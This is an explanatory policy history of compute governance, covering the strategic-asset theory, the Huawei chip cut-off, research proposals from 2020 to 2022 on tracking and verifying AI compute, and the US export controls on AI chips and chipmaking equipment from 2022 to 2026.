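Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods deserve a government's special attention. They proposed that an asset's strategic level is the product of three factors:

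strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is an effect on others that the buyer and seller ignore, such as the risk to national security when a company sells a machine to a rival's fab. Nationalisation is how far these effects fall on one country rather than on everyone. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. A vaccine may be very important and protect people who never buy it, but it scores lower on nationalisation because much of that protection crosses borders.

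Ding and Dafoe also described three ways in which such effects arise. In some industries, such as lithography, early leaders are hard to catch because they have scale and experience that newcomers lack. Some technologies benefit the rest of the economy in ways their makers cannot charge for. And some goods, such as the chips China imports, make a country dependent on a foreign supplier who might stop selling.

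This theory is about national interest, so it doesn't account for danger to the world as a whole. And if dependence on foreign chips is a reason for the United States to guard its suppliers, it is an equally good reason for China to replace them.

### The Huawei cut-off

The American government tried the method on a company before using it on a country. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on a list of foreign entities that American firms could not sell to without a licence. The government was mainly worried about the security of mobile networks, and AI was a minor concern at most. The rule mostly covered goods shipped from the United States and foreign goods with substantial American content, so TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. Huawei also began to replace its American suppliers. Khan reports that leading American chip firms had median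 revenue declines of 4 to 9 per cent.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Any fab that used certain American equipment or software now needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei bought from other designers. Every advanced fab needed American machines, so the rule applied to TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei in September.

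The United States had used its position in chipmaking equipment to control chips made abroad, without asking Taiwan or anyone else to pass a law. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. This test of denying chips to a single large firm succeeded in the short run. But Huawei survived and later had its AI chips made through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips made up about 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025.

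The wider harm is harder to measure. Bown (2021) counted the shift in American trade policy among the biggest causes of the chip shortage that stopped car factories during the pandemic. By May 2021 buyers were waiting 18 weeks for an order, four weeks longer than at the previous peak. Khan, who supported controls on equipment, questioned how much security the United States had gained from this control if the country had already barred Huawei from its critical networks.

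In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, set a target of keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. To meet it, the commission recommended export controls, particularly on manufacturing equipment, as the lawyer Abdelhady noted in an article on AI and semiconductor controls.

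The two-generation lead the commission wanted means roughly four times as many transistors in the same area, or about four years. Khan put China's best fabs three generations and six years behind, so by this measure the United States and its allies already had that lead. A ban on sales of 16 nm equipment becomes a greater handicap every year as the frontier advances, but a two-generation limit moves with the frontier and could let China have better machines over time. The IAEA's significant quantity stays the same because the physics of a bomb does not change.

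### Domestic substitution

Critics of export controls argued that the controls would speed up the industry they were meant to slow. Flynn accepted this about chips. The same reasoning applies to equipment, and Chinese spending supports it. Of the first $12.7 billion that one Chinese state fund spent on the chip industry, 65 per cent went to fabs and only 8 per cent to equipment and materials. China had not tried very hard to build its own machines, because it could buy them. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, also notes that controls on AI chips and foreign fabs give China an incentive to produce its own.

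However, China had wanted independence long before the controls, although they could add to its motivation. *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a series of large Chinese investment programmes that failed and the government's continued efforts. By 2020 the government planned to spend $150 billion over ten years. State subsidies to SMIC came to more than 40 per cent of its revenue, against 1 to 3 per cent at Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

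Whether an export ban does more harm than good depends on the machine. China's AMEC made etching tools good enough for TSMC's 5 nm production, and in 2016 the United States removed such tools from its control list because a ban no longer made sense. In lithography, by contrast, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had reportedly built a 90 nm machine, but no fab used it to mass-produce chips. The company planned a 28 nm model for 2021 or 2022, which Khan expected to process less than a third as many wafers as competing foreign machines. Given such differences, the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) sensibly recommended that allies impose controls together and lift them once the allies are no longer the only suppliers.

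Khan and Flynn also proposed that China still be sold ordinary commercial chips, so that Chinese fabs would have to compete with TSMC for customers while using older machines. They estimated that equipment controls would reduce China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent after adjustment for quality. The estimate assumes that China could not replace the machines as they wore out. The policy also relies on governments to keep the chips from the Chinese military, which is hard to verify once the chips have shipped. The American rules of October 2022 instead restricted AI chips and equipment together.

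Controls also had to be bearable for the companies that lost sales. Khan estimated the damage from a total ban on fab equipment:

$13.2 billion of Chinese spending a year × 94% from the US, Japan and the Netherlands × 45% gross margin × 2 years = $11.2 billion

Khan assumed that machine sales would suffer for only two years, because the world would still need the same number of chips and fabs elsewhere would eventually buy the machines that China could not. A ban at 45 nm and below would cost the firms $8.2 billion, while one at 16 nm and below would cost only $920 million because China had hardly any fabs at that level. Khan suggested that governments give the firms research funding equal to the cost, which might also persuade allies to join.

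China could also retaliate. Pottinger (2023), a former American deputy national security adviser, cites a 2020 address in which Xi Jinping called for foreign production chains to depend more on China, to deter anyone from cutting off its supplies. Farrell and Newman described the same idea of leverage. Khan recognised that China could restrict gallium and rare earths, but thought drastic action unlikely because it would drive customers away. That forecast was too hopeful. In 2023 China began to require licences for gallium exports, and the next year it stopped sales to the United States.

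### National advantage

CSET's researchers wanted the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China. Khan and Flynn wrote about surveillance, hypersonic weapons and American influence over Beijing, and hoped that new fabs would open in friendly countries. They based their conclusion on trade statistics and export law, and neither their paper nor Flynn's brief compares chips with fissile material.

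A government can deny chips to a rival without the rival's consent, but a safety treaty requires that consent. A country that has just lost access to ASML's machines has little reason to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and good reason to build a supply chain hidden from foreigners. The nuclear system offers states without weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspection. Khan and Flynn's open market in commercial chips might have served a similar purpose, but they presented it as a way to weaken Chinese fabs.

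The people who cared about national advantage and those who worried about dangerous AI knew each other well. Flynn thanked Jade Leung and Amanda Askell for help with the brief, and Khan co-wrote the 2021 review of American policy tools by Fischer and colleagues, which came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Khan suggests in a one-page box in his own policy brief, headed "An AI Governance Proposal", that the United States and its allies track who buys advanced AI chips and restrict sales to anyone who develops AI unsafely.

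## What did researchers propose to do with compute before 2023?

Khan's suggestion that governments track who buys AI chips was one of several proposals about compute from 2020 to 2022. Other researchers wanted to standardise how developers count compute, build chips whose past computations could be verified, make cloud companies supervise their customers, or look for AI chips inside weapons. Most were working on a narrower problem than finding an equivalent of uranium, such as how a company could show outsiders that it was keeping its promises, and turned to compute because it was physical.

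### The name "compute governance"

Researchers were using the phrase "compute governance" by June 2021, when *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected projects that people at the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped someone would take up. Markus Anderljung titled one part "Compute Governance ideas" without defining the term, so he probably expected readers to know it. He thought compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it uses energy, takes up space and comes from a concentrated industry. For this argument he cited Khan and colleagues' supply chain study, an unpublished paper by the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin and forthcoming work by Miles Brundage of OpenAI. The phrase may well have circulated in drafts before it appeared in public.

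Anderljung also described CSET's older research on China's access to chips as the best-explored part of compute governance, although Khan and Flynn had presented it as a matter of national advantage.

The computer engineer Lennart Heim gave the subject a longer introduction in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series he posted on online forums in the autumn of 2021. "Transformative" AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Heim explained what compute consists of, including the memory and connections that let chips work together, and discussed ways to forecast its growth. He ended the series with a list of open research questions. The third part had "Compute Governance" in its title, but the term was not yet standard. In 2022 other authors still wrote about compute as a "unit" of regulation or about restricting "compute infrastructure".

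### Counting and reporting

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) contained the earliest detailed proposals. Companies had published many ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and covered ways to support "verifiable claims", or statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. Its 59 authors included Khan, Flynn, Anderljung, Haydn Belfield, Jack Clark and Paul Scharre, who all also wrote about compute elsewhere. The later proposals are therefore less independent of one another than their number suggests.

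Brundage and colleagues found that developers had no common standard for reporting compute. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and many training runs mix the two. A project may also use several kinds of chip, or start from a model that someone else has already trained. Two developers could therefore both report 10^23 FLOP and mean different things. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for a single project's compute use in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They did not want to make this compulsory and were unsure who should see the results.

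An auditor could use the figures to look for activity that a company had not reported. Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 A100 chips and runs them all year at the speed Lohn and Musser cite for a large language model:

1,000 chips × 163 × 10^12 operations a second × 31.5 million seconds = 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP

If the laboratory reports one project the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, it has accounted for 6 per cent of its capacity. The auditor can ask what happened to the rest, which would be enough for 15 more such projects. But unlike missing uranium, missing compute is not suspicious in itself, because the chips may have been idle or answering customers' questions. The check also works only if the auditor knows about every chip the laboratory owns or rents.

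Outsiders can estimate some of this from published research. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the same date. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months.

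A regulator could set a reporting threshold within that gap between the largest models and the rest, so that it would affect a few companies but not most researchers. The threshold would have to rise over time, or ordinary projects would soon cross it. The dataset depends on what developers choose to publish, so it can show roughly where the frontier is but cannot reveal a secret training run.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments do this kind of measuring themselves. Their model was the American standards agency NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Most of their proposal concerns products already on sale and progress in published research, but it also treats compute use as an early warning. Since the abilities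 of language models depend on the compute used to train them, a government that knew who was using a lot of it would know who was likely to build the most capable systems. They also suggested that governments track how much of each input to AI development different actors control, including the means of producing chips.

It is not clear how a government would find out about a training run that a company had not announced. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine commercial systems much as an ordinary customer would, without special access to company secrets. This is enough to test a face recognition product, but it would not reveal an unannounced run. Apart from some confidential exchanges about security threats, their plan did not require companies to disclose training runs. Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still calling for governments to make AI developers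 report their stocks of hardware.

### Chips that prove what they ran

Brundage and colleagues also wanted AI chips to have better security features. Their starting point was the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. An iPhone, for example, keeps the data for face recognition in one. A related technique, remote attestation, lets a computer prove to somebody far away what it is running:

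1. The manufacturer stores a secret key where the computer's owner cannot read it.
2. The computer measures some property of itself, such as which version of a program it has loaded.
3. It signs the measurement with the key.
4. The other party checks the signature.

A cloud customer could use this to check that the provider had run the model the customer paid for, instead of a cheaper one. In principle, a developer could use it to convince an auditor.

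The most interesting possibility for the comparison with uranium was a guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip. A model locked this way would be no easier to copy than the chip itself. The lock would protect a company's weights from theft, but it would not stop a developer from giving weights away unless a government required its use.

In 2020 much of this did not exist for AI hardware. Researchers had trained a small image recognition network inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy was 90.8 per cent instead of 92.4. Specialised AI chips had no enclaves, and designers would have to pay to develop one for each new generation. Researchers had also found ways to break existing enclaves. Nvidia then built a similar protection into its H100, which it announced in March 2022. Proving facts about a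 whole training run is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists open questions about how chips could reliably report the amount of compute used or the location of a cluster.

### Inspecting weapons for AI chips

In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a known number of operations a second, and its makers need physical materials that others can count, track and inspect. They suggested that export controls and on-site inspections might therefore work for computing hardware as they do for other goods. This resembles the argument for controlling fissile material, but their example was a possible bottleneck in manufacturing lethal autonomous weapons. They described the discussion as exploratory and did not propose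 a scheme for inspections.

In *AI Verification*, a CSET brief, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed how inspectors might examine a finished weapon. He addressed Horowitz's problem that an autonomous drone looks the same as a piloted one. States would be unlikely to let rivals read all of a drone's software, so he proposed giving inspectors access to only some parts. The system that releases weapons would be a "verification zone", and parts irrelevant to the treaty, such as fuel management, could stay closed. Inspectors would then trace where the command to fire comes from. If it could come from a closed part, they would have to assume that AI might give it.

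A simpler check is to look for AI chips. If the weapons system has none, and has no connection to a part that does, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt expected such chips to become a reliable sign of AI. He cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years, 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be built for one kind of task. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. He thought they might be enough for a small drone, whereas a large autonomous aircraft would probably need faster chips. He recommended using the check first, to identify which weapons deserved a closer look.

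Owners can also change the software once inspectors have left. Mittelsteadt suggested recording a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string of characters that changes completely if any part of the code changes. An inspector can keep the hash without learning the code and compare it with a new one on the next visit. Another method would use a sensor to record the faint electromagnetic signals from the drone's electronics and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by the American defence agency DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. A military drone would be harder to monitor, because power lines, radar jammers and the ageing of its circuits can all affect the signals. Both methods detect only that something has changed, so they would also flag every legitimate update.

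Mittelsteadt accepted that some cheating would remain possible. He borrowed a standard from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification was good enough if it exposed a serious violation in time to respond. The IAEA's conversion times serve the same purpose, but even the shortest allows about a week, whereas an army might load new software onto a fleet of drones in an afternoon.

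His inspectors would count the chips that run AI, while most other proposals concerned the chips that train it. If inspectors found no such chip in a drone, they still would not know what the country was training in its data centres.

### Cloud companies as supervisors

Even large AI laboratories rented much of their compute from cloud companies, so a single provider had influence over many developers. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that providers already checked who their customers were and had rules about acceptable use. They proposed extending these practices to cover the misuse of AI. Anderljung and Carlier went further, asking whether providers could find out how much compute each customer had and what it was for, and whether some customers' compute should be capped.

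Avin suggested the most concrete version in unpublished work on sliding-scale regulation, in which the rules get stricter the more compute someone has. Anyone with access to a large amount would have to tell a regulator what they were using it for, lying would be illegal, and the regulator would make spot checks. Of the proposals made in these years, this one most resembles nuclear safeguards, since it combines a declaration with inspections and concentrates on the largest holdings. But the scheme, as Anderljung summarised it, had no figures for what counted as large, and nothing comparable to a significant quantity from which to derive them.

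A customer might try to stay under a limit by renting compute from several companies, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. Splitting up a training run would be harder, at least for one like GPT-3's, because the chips needed very fast connections to one another. Moving to a more tolerant company was easier. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which people had used to organise the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was back online with another provider about a month later. Anderljung thought it would have returned sooner with more money and expertise. He expected customers to leave strict countries as well as strict companies, and concluded that compute governance would need international coordination.

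He also left open whether governments should start with cloud companies or chip suppliers. Cloud companies can see more of what a customer is doing, but the heaviest users often own their hardware, and fewer firms sell chips than sell cloud services. Export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement already covered certain advanced chips but did not stop foreign customers from renting them over the internet. Governments could reinterpret the rules to include renting, though Anderljung worried that this would make compute governance look like a national security matter and make a global agreement less likely.

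Anderljung listed controls on nuclear materials among the fields that might hold lessons, along with DNA synthesis, social media and the rules that make banks identify their customers. The banking rules are perhaps the closest match, because cloud companies, like banks, would monitor customers and transactions. He recognised that even good supervision would fail if a small amount of compute could do great harm, if developers could spread their work over many untraceable machines, or if the danger came from a government with its own chips.

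### Compute for universities

Some proposals would have given more people access to compute. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to fund much more compute for academics, partly because independent researchers cannot check a company's claims about a large model if they cannot afford to run or rebuild one. In its defence bill for 2021, Congress set up a task force to consider a national research cloud that would offer computing power and data.

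Anderljung and Carlier asked why governments should give researchers compute instead of money, which could also pay for staff or data. Compute is cheaper in bulk, and universities may make it awkward to spend millions of dollars on it. But academics are rewarded for citations, and hiring another researcher may produce more citations than one enormous training run. If so, free compute alone would not let universities compete with the large companies.

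A compute fund lets more people train large models, which makes supervision harder in one respect. But the government would own or rent the machines and could set conditions for using them, as nuclear suppliers do. Anderljung mentioned that a body such as the United Nations might come to control a large amount of compute for the public good.

### Competition law

In *Compute and Antitrust*, an August 2022 article on the legal website Verfassungsblog, Belfield and Hua (2022) argued that competition authorities had neglected compute while spending years on how technology companies used data. They thought breaches involving compute would be easier to detect than those involving data or skill, which are hard to compare between companies. They also thought breaches involving compute would be easier to put right. An authority can order a company to sell a data centre, but if it orders the company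 to transfer a research team, the researchers may resign, and making a company share data may conflict with privacy law.

They saw uses for all four main branches of competition law:

- **Mergers:** authorities can stop one supplier from buying another. Nvidia had given up its plan to buy Arm in February 2022 after regulators objected.
- **Abuse of dominance:** authorities can act if a cloud company ties customers to its own services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61 per cent of the cloud market between them.
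- **Cartels:** chipmakers might agree on common security features, which could help safety but might also shut out new competitors.
- **State aid:** the European Union was preparing to allow subsidies for chip factories that would not otherwise be built.

The market shares they report also depend heavily on how the market is defined. They give Intel 62 per cent of graphics processors and Nvidia 20, whereas Khan and colleagues gave Nvidia 73 per cent. Intel's share includes the simple graphics circuits built into ordinary computers, which nobody uses to train a large model. An authority that relied on that figure would miss Nvidia, the company that mattered most for AI.

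Competition law can conflict with the other proposals. A government that wants to monitor compute benefits from having few suppliers, while competition authorities generally want more of them. The law can also obstruct voluntary safety measures. Brundage and colleagues noted that American courts had consistently refused to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition, including when a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price was dangerous. Suppliers might therefore need a law requiring them to refuse service to reckless developers before they could jointly do so. Competition bodies have since taken more interest in the subject, and the OECD has said that each level of the industry often has only a few suppliers.

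### Powers the American government already had

New laws take time, so the powers governments already had mattered. Fischer and colleagues ranked ten existing US government powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security reasons. Federal research spending came first, restrictions on foreign investment second and export controls third. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence, came eighth, just ahead of antitrust enforcement.

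The researchers were right to expect export controls, but the Defense Production Act became important sooner than its low ranking suggested. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to make companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a requirement that lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) named the act and export rules among the most promising powers for tracking and licensing advanced models. The earlier ranking was based on which powers officials were likely to use, and in 2021 few officials were trying to oversee training runs, so a power suited to that job ranked low.

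### Diffuse software, concentrated chips

In October 2022, Scharre and Megan Lamberth returned to the arms control scholars' old objection that AI was diffuse. They agreed that it was, and thought a ban on all military AI was about as realistic as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. But states had banned particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and might do the same for particular uses of AI.

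From a review of attempts at arms control since antiquity, they concluded that success depends on whether states want an agreement and whether they can make it work. States have to weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. An agreement is more workable if its rules are clear, states are able to obey them, each side can tell whether the others comply, and few states need to take part. Diffuse technology does badly on the last point because so many states have it. Software also makes compliance hard to see, and Scharre and Lamberth considered four ways around this:

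| What states would agree to | How others would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open military software to inspection | Inspectors examine weapons and facilities | The owner can update the software after they leave |
| Limit physical features, such as size or payload | Observe the weapons from outside | The limit also applies to weapons without AI |
| Limit behaviour, such as how robot ships approach other vessels | Watch the systems in operation | Some uses, such as nuclear command, stay hidden |
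| Restrict AI chips or large-scale compute | Track the hardware | Chipmaking may spread, or AI may need less compute |

The first three deal with finished weapons, as did most earlier work on military AI. Under the second, for example, states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban them all, regardless of how capable their software was.

Restricting compute is another way to address diffusion. Perhaps a hundred states could use military AI, but if only a few can make the chips, an agreement among those few might limit what the rest can do. Scharre and Lamberth pointed to the Huawei case and thought similar measures could control access to AI hardware as long as production stayed concentrated. CSET's researchers could be right about who could supply AI even if the older scholars were right about who could use it.

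The researchers thought controls on specialised chips would work only if the forbidden weapon needed those chips, and many small drones do not. Limits on large-scale compute would work only if outsiders could observe or track it. More efficient methods might also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and the researchers were unsure how long developers would keep paying for larger training runs. It was also uncertain whether chipmaking would stay concentrated, since China and the United States were both spending heavily to make more chips at home.

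The Huawei case is evidence that denying access to chips can work, but it is little help in judging whether two rivals could use chips to verify each other's restraint, because both would have to agree to the verification.

Scharre and Lamberth recommended controls on key points in the supply chain to keep it concentrated, but warned that a country cut off from a vital technology may work harder to make its own. Anderljung had favoured using the bottleneck sparingly, at least at first. He thought it was valuable mainly because it made countries depend on one another and let the United States and its allies see where advanced chips went, and he guessed that American policymakers would find it very difficult not to overuse it. CNAS (2022) published Scharre and Lamberth's paper on 12 October, five days after the American government announced sweeping restrictions on the sale of advanced chips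 and chipmaking equipment to China.

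## What happened when governments restricted AI chips?

The American export controls of 7 October 2022 were the first broad test of controlling AI through chips. Earlier controls had named particular buyers, such as Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers every buyer in China and restricts chips, the machines that make them and help from American engineers.

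The Bureau justified the restrictions by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It did not cite accidents with advanced AI, which worried many of the researchers interested in compute.

### Two numbers on a data sheet

A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
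2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Bureau uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims, so an exporter can calculate the score from published specifications, whereas the 2020 rule on satellite-imagery software had offered no such test.

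In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October, the political analyst Gregory Allen explained that officials wanted the second condition to restrict chips built for large training clusters, but not equally fast chips that work alone, such as those in video game consoles. Allen had compared AI with nuclear technology in a 2017 report with Taniel Chan.

Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. The Bureau also restricted a wider range of parts if the exporter knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. This definition is the closest the rule comes to the IAEA's significant quantity, because it sets an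 amount of computing power in one place. But the Bureau did not base that amount on what someone would need to cause a particular harm.

### Machines, foreign factories and American staff

The limits on manufacturing equipment depend on what a fab makes, starting at 16 nm for processors with modern three-dimensional transistors, 18 nm for working memory (DRAM) and 128 layers for flash storage (NAND). Chinese fabs already at those levels also lost access to older American equipment. SMIC had only begun mass production at 14 nm that year, eight years after Intel, and Allen thought Washington was trying to shut the production line down. The controls went further than the two-generation lead that the NSCAI had recommended. The Bureau also restricted components that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

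Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have achieved little. The Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei in 2020, to advanced chips bound for anyone in China. A foreign fab that used American software or equipment now needed a licence to make such chips for a Chinese designer. For 28 Chinese organisations already on its list, including supercomputing centres and the face recognition company Megvii, the Bureau controlled a broader range of foreign-made goods.

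The last part of the rule also controlled expertise. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if they only serviced foreign machines otherwise outside American jurisdiction. The older rules generally required a licence only if they knew their work contributed to a weapon. The Bureau argued that military-civil fusion made this too hard to determine, and it dropped the condition for advanced chipmaking.

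The restriction on Americans took effect on 12 October, nine days before the one on chips. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who then had to consider whether they could keep their jobs. Some people could avoid the rule by changing nationality, and Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship.

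Restricting what Americans could do was a more practical way to control talent than expelling foreign researchers, because it sent nobody home with new skills. The new licence requirement for chip technology did not cover deemed exports, so it did not affect most Chinese engineers at American companies. Chipmaking machines also need constant attention, and Allen noted that the suppliers' engineers often work on site to repair equipment and solve problems. A government can withhold this help because customers need it regularly, whereas someone who has learned to train a neural network no longer depends on whoever taught them.

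### How to build a legal chip

Nvidia's A100 exceeded the processing limit by 4 per cent, because its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second. The chip would have been legal with either a slightly slower processor or slower links. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processor speed as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second.

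The cost of this change depends on how long the chips spend waiting for data from one another. If an A100 spends a fraction *s* of a training run on these links, and the rest of the work takes as long as before, the run on A800s takes:

relative time = (1 − s) + s × 600/400 = 1 + 0.5s

Training takes only 5 per cent longer when the links account for a tenth of the training time, and 10 per cent longer when they account for a fifth. Engineers can often avoid part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data moves between them.

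The rule left a larger gap for the H100, the A100's successor. The H100 scored more than three times the processing limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800, which had the full processing speed of an H100 but links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The same formula gives 1 + 1.25s, so a run that spends a tenth of its time on the links would take an eighth longer.

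| Nvidia chip | Speed × bits | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal | Legal |

A limit on enrichment has a similar weakness. A country that stops just below the 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium has already done about 90 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. But uranium at 19.9 per cent still has to go back through centrifuges before it is much use in a weapon, and inspectors can watch for that step, whereas an A800 can train a model as soon as it arrives. Collecting more uranium also doesn't raise its enrichment level, but a company can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

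The Bureau had intended to allow some chip sales below the limit. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that legal sales of weaker chips were supposed to keep Chinese designers from capturing the whole Chinese market. Designers such as Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the rule. Khan and Flynn had made much the same argument for selling commercial chips to China. The argument reasonably supports selling slower chips, but it hardly required selling one with the H100's full processing speed.

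### What analysts expected in 2022

The government had disclosed part of the policy in September, when it told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics said this would help the Chinese chip industry by sending Nvidia's customers to Chinese companies. Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia, which by one estimate had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Programmers also found it hard to give up Nvidia's CUDA software.

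Allen thought this criticism was right about the September measures but not about the full policy. Under the full policy, China would lose foreign chips as well as the design software, manufacturing equipment and machine components it needed to replace them. He described the aim as "strangling with an intent to kill". He thought a ban on military customers alone would fail, because China's National University of Defense Technology had kept obtaining Intel's Xeon processors through shell companies after the 2015 ban. Flynn had used the same ban to show that China could design its own processors, but Allen's example suggests that it did not always need to.

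Allen still saw one way around the controls. Chinese companies could design chips at home with pirated copies of older software and make them on older equipment, which they had been buying in far larger quantities than they seemed to need. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, so this route was open at least for phones. Allen had also warned that Chinese fabs might have to slow or stop production without American parts and engineers, but SMIC's advanced lines kept running.

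Allen's colleagues were cautious about how long the policy would work. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* argued that lasting success would require new institutions, legal powers and expertise in industry and government. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether Washington had acted too early, using up leverage it might want later, and what it had given up by acting before its allies agreed. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, so the United States did not lose their support by acting alone. But the delay gave Chinese fabs time to stock up on equipment, and China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023.

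People concerned with catastrophic risk were also unsure how to judge the rule. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a forum post written soon after the announcement, summarised the controls and then mostly listed questions about their effects on such risks. Slower Chinese progress might give everyone more time, but the controls could also make cooperation between the two countries less likely.

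### Four years of revisions

In October 2023, the Bureau closed the gap that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800. It removed the condition on links and judged chips mainly by total processing performance, with a stricter standard for chips with high performance for their area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* records that sellers also had to notify the Bureau before exporting certain chips just below the limit, and that chips for consumer products were exempt. The new rule applied to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the restrictions by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

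Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only 2,368 for processing but had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters more for running a finished language model than for training one, because running it requires reading its weights repeatedly. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI equates them to about 220,000 H100s, but this understates their value for running models because it is based only on 8-bit processing speed.

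In December 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, along with more manufacturing equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites the analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The most ambitious rule was the "AI diffusion" rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that it divided countries into three groups and offered exceptions for low-risk sales. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced quantity limits, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off. The rule also covered the weights of the most compute-intensive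 closed models, which no earlier American control had specifically covered.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so nobody knows whether governments could license AI chips worldwide. Worldwide licensing would have been a much closer parallel to nuclear export controls than a ban on one country. The older restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad survived, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* noted after the Bureau issued a reminder in May 2026.

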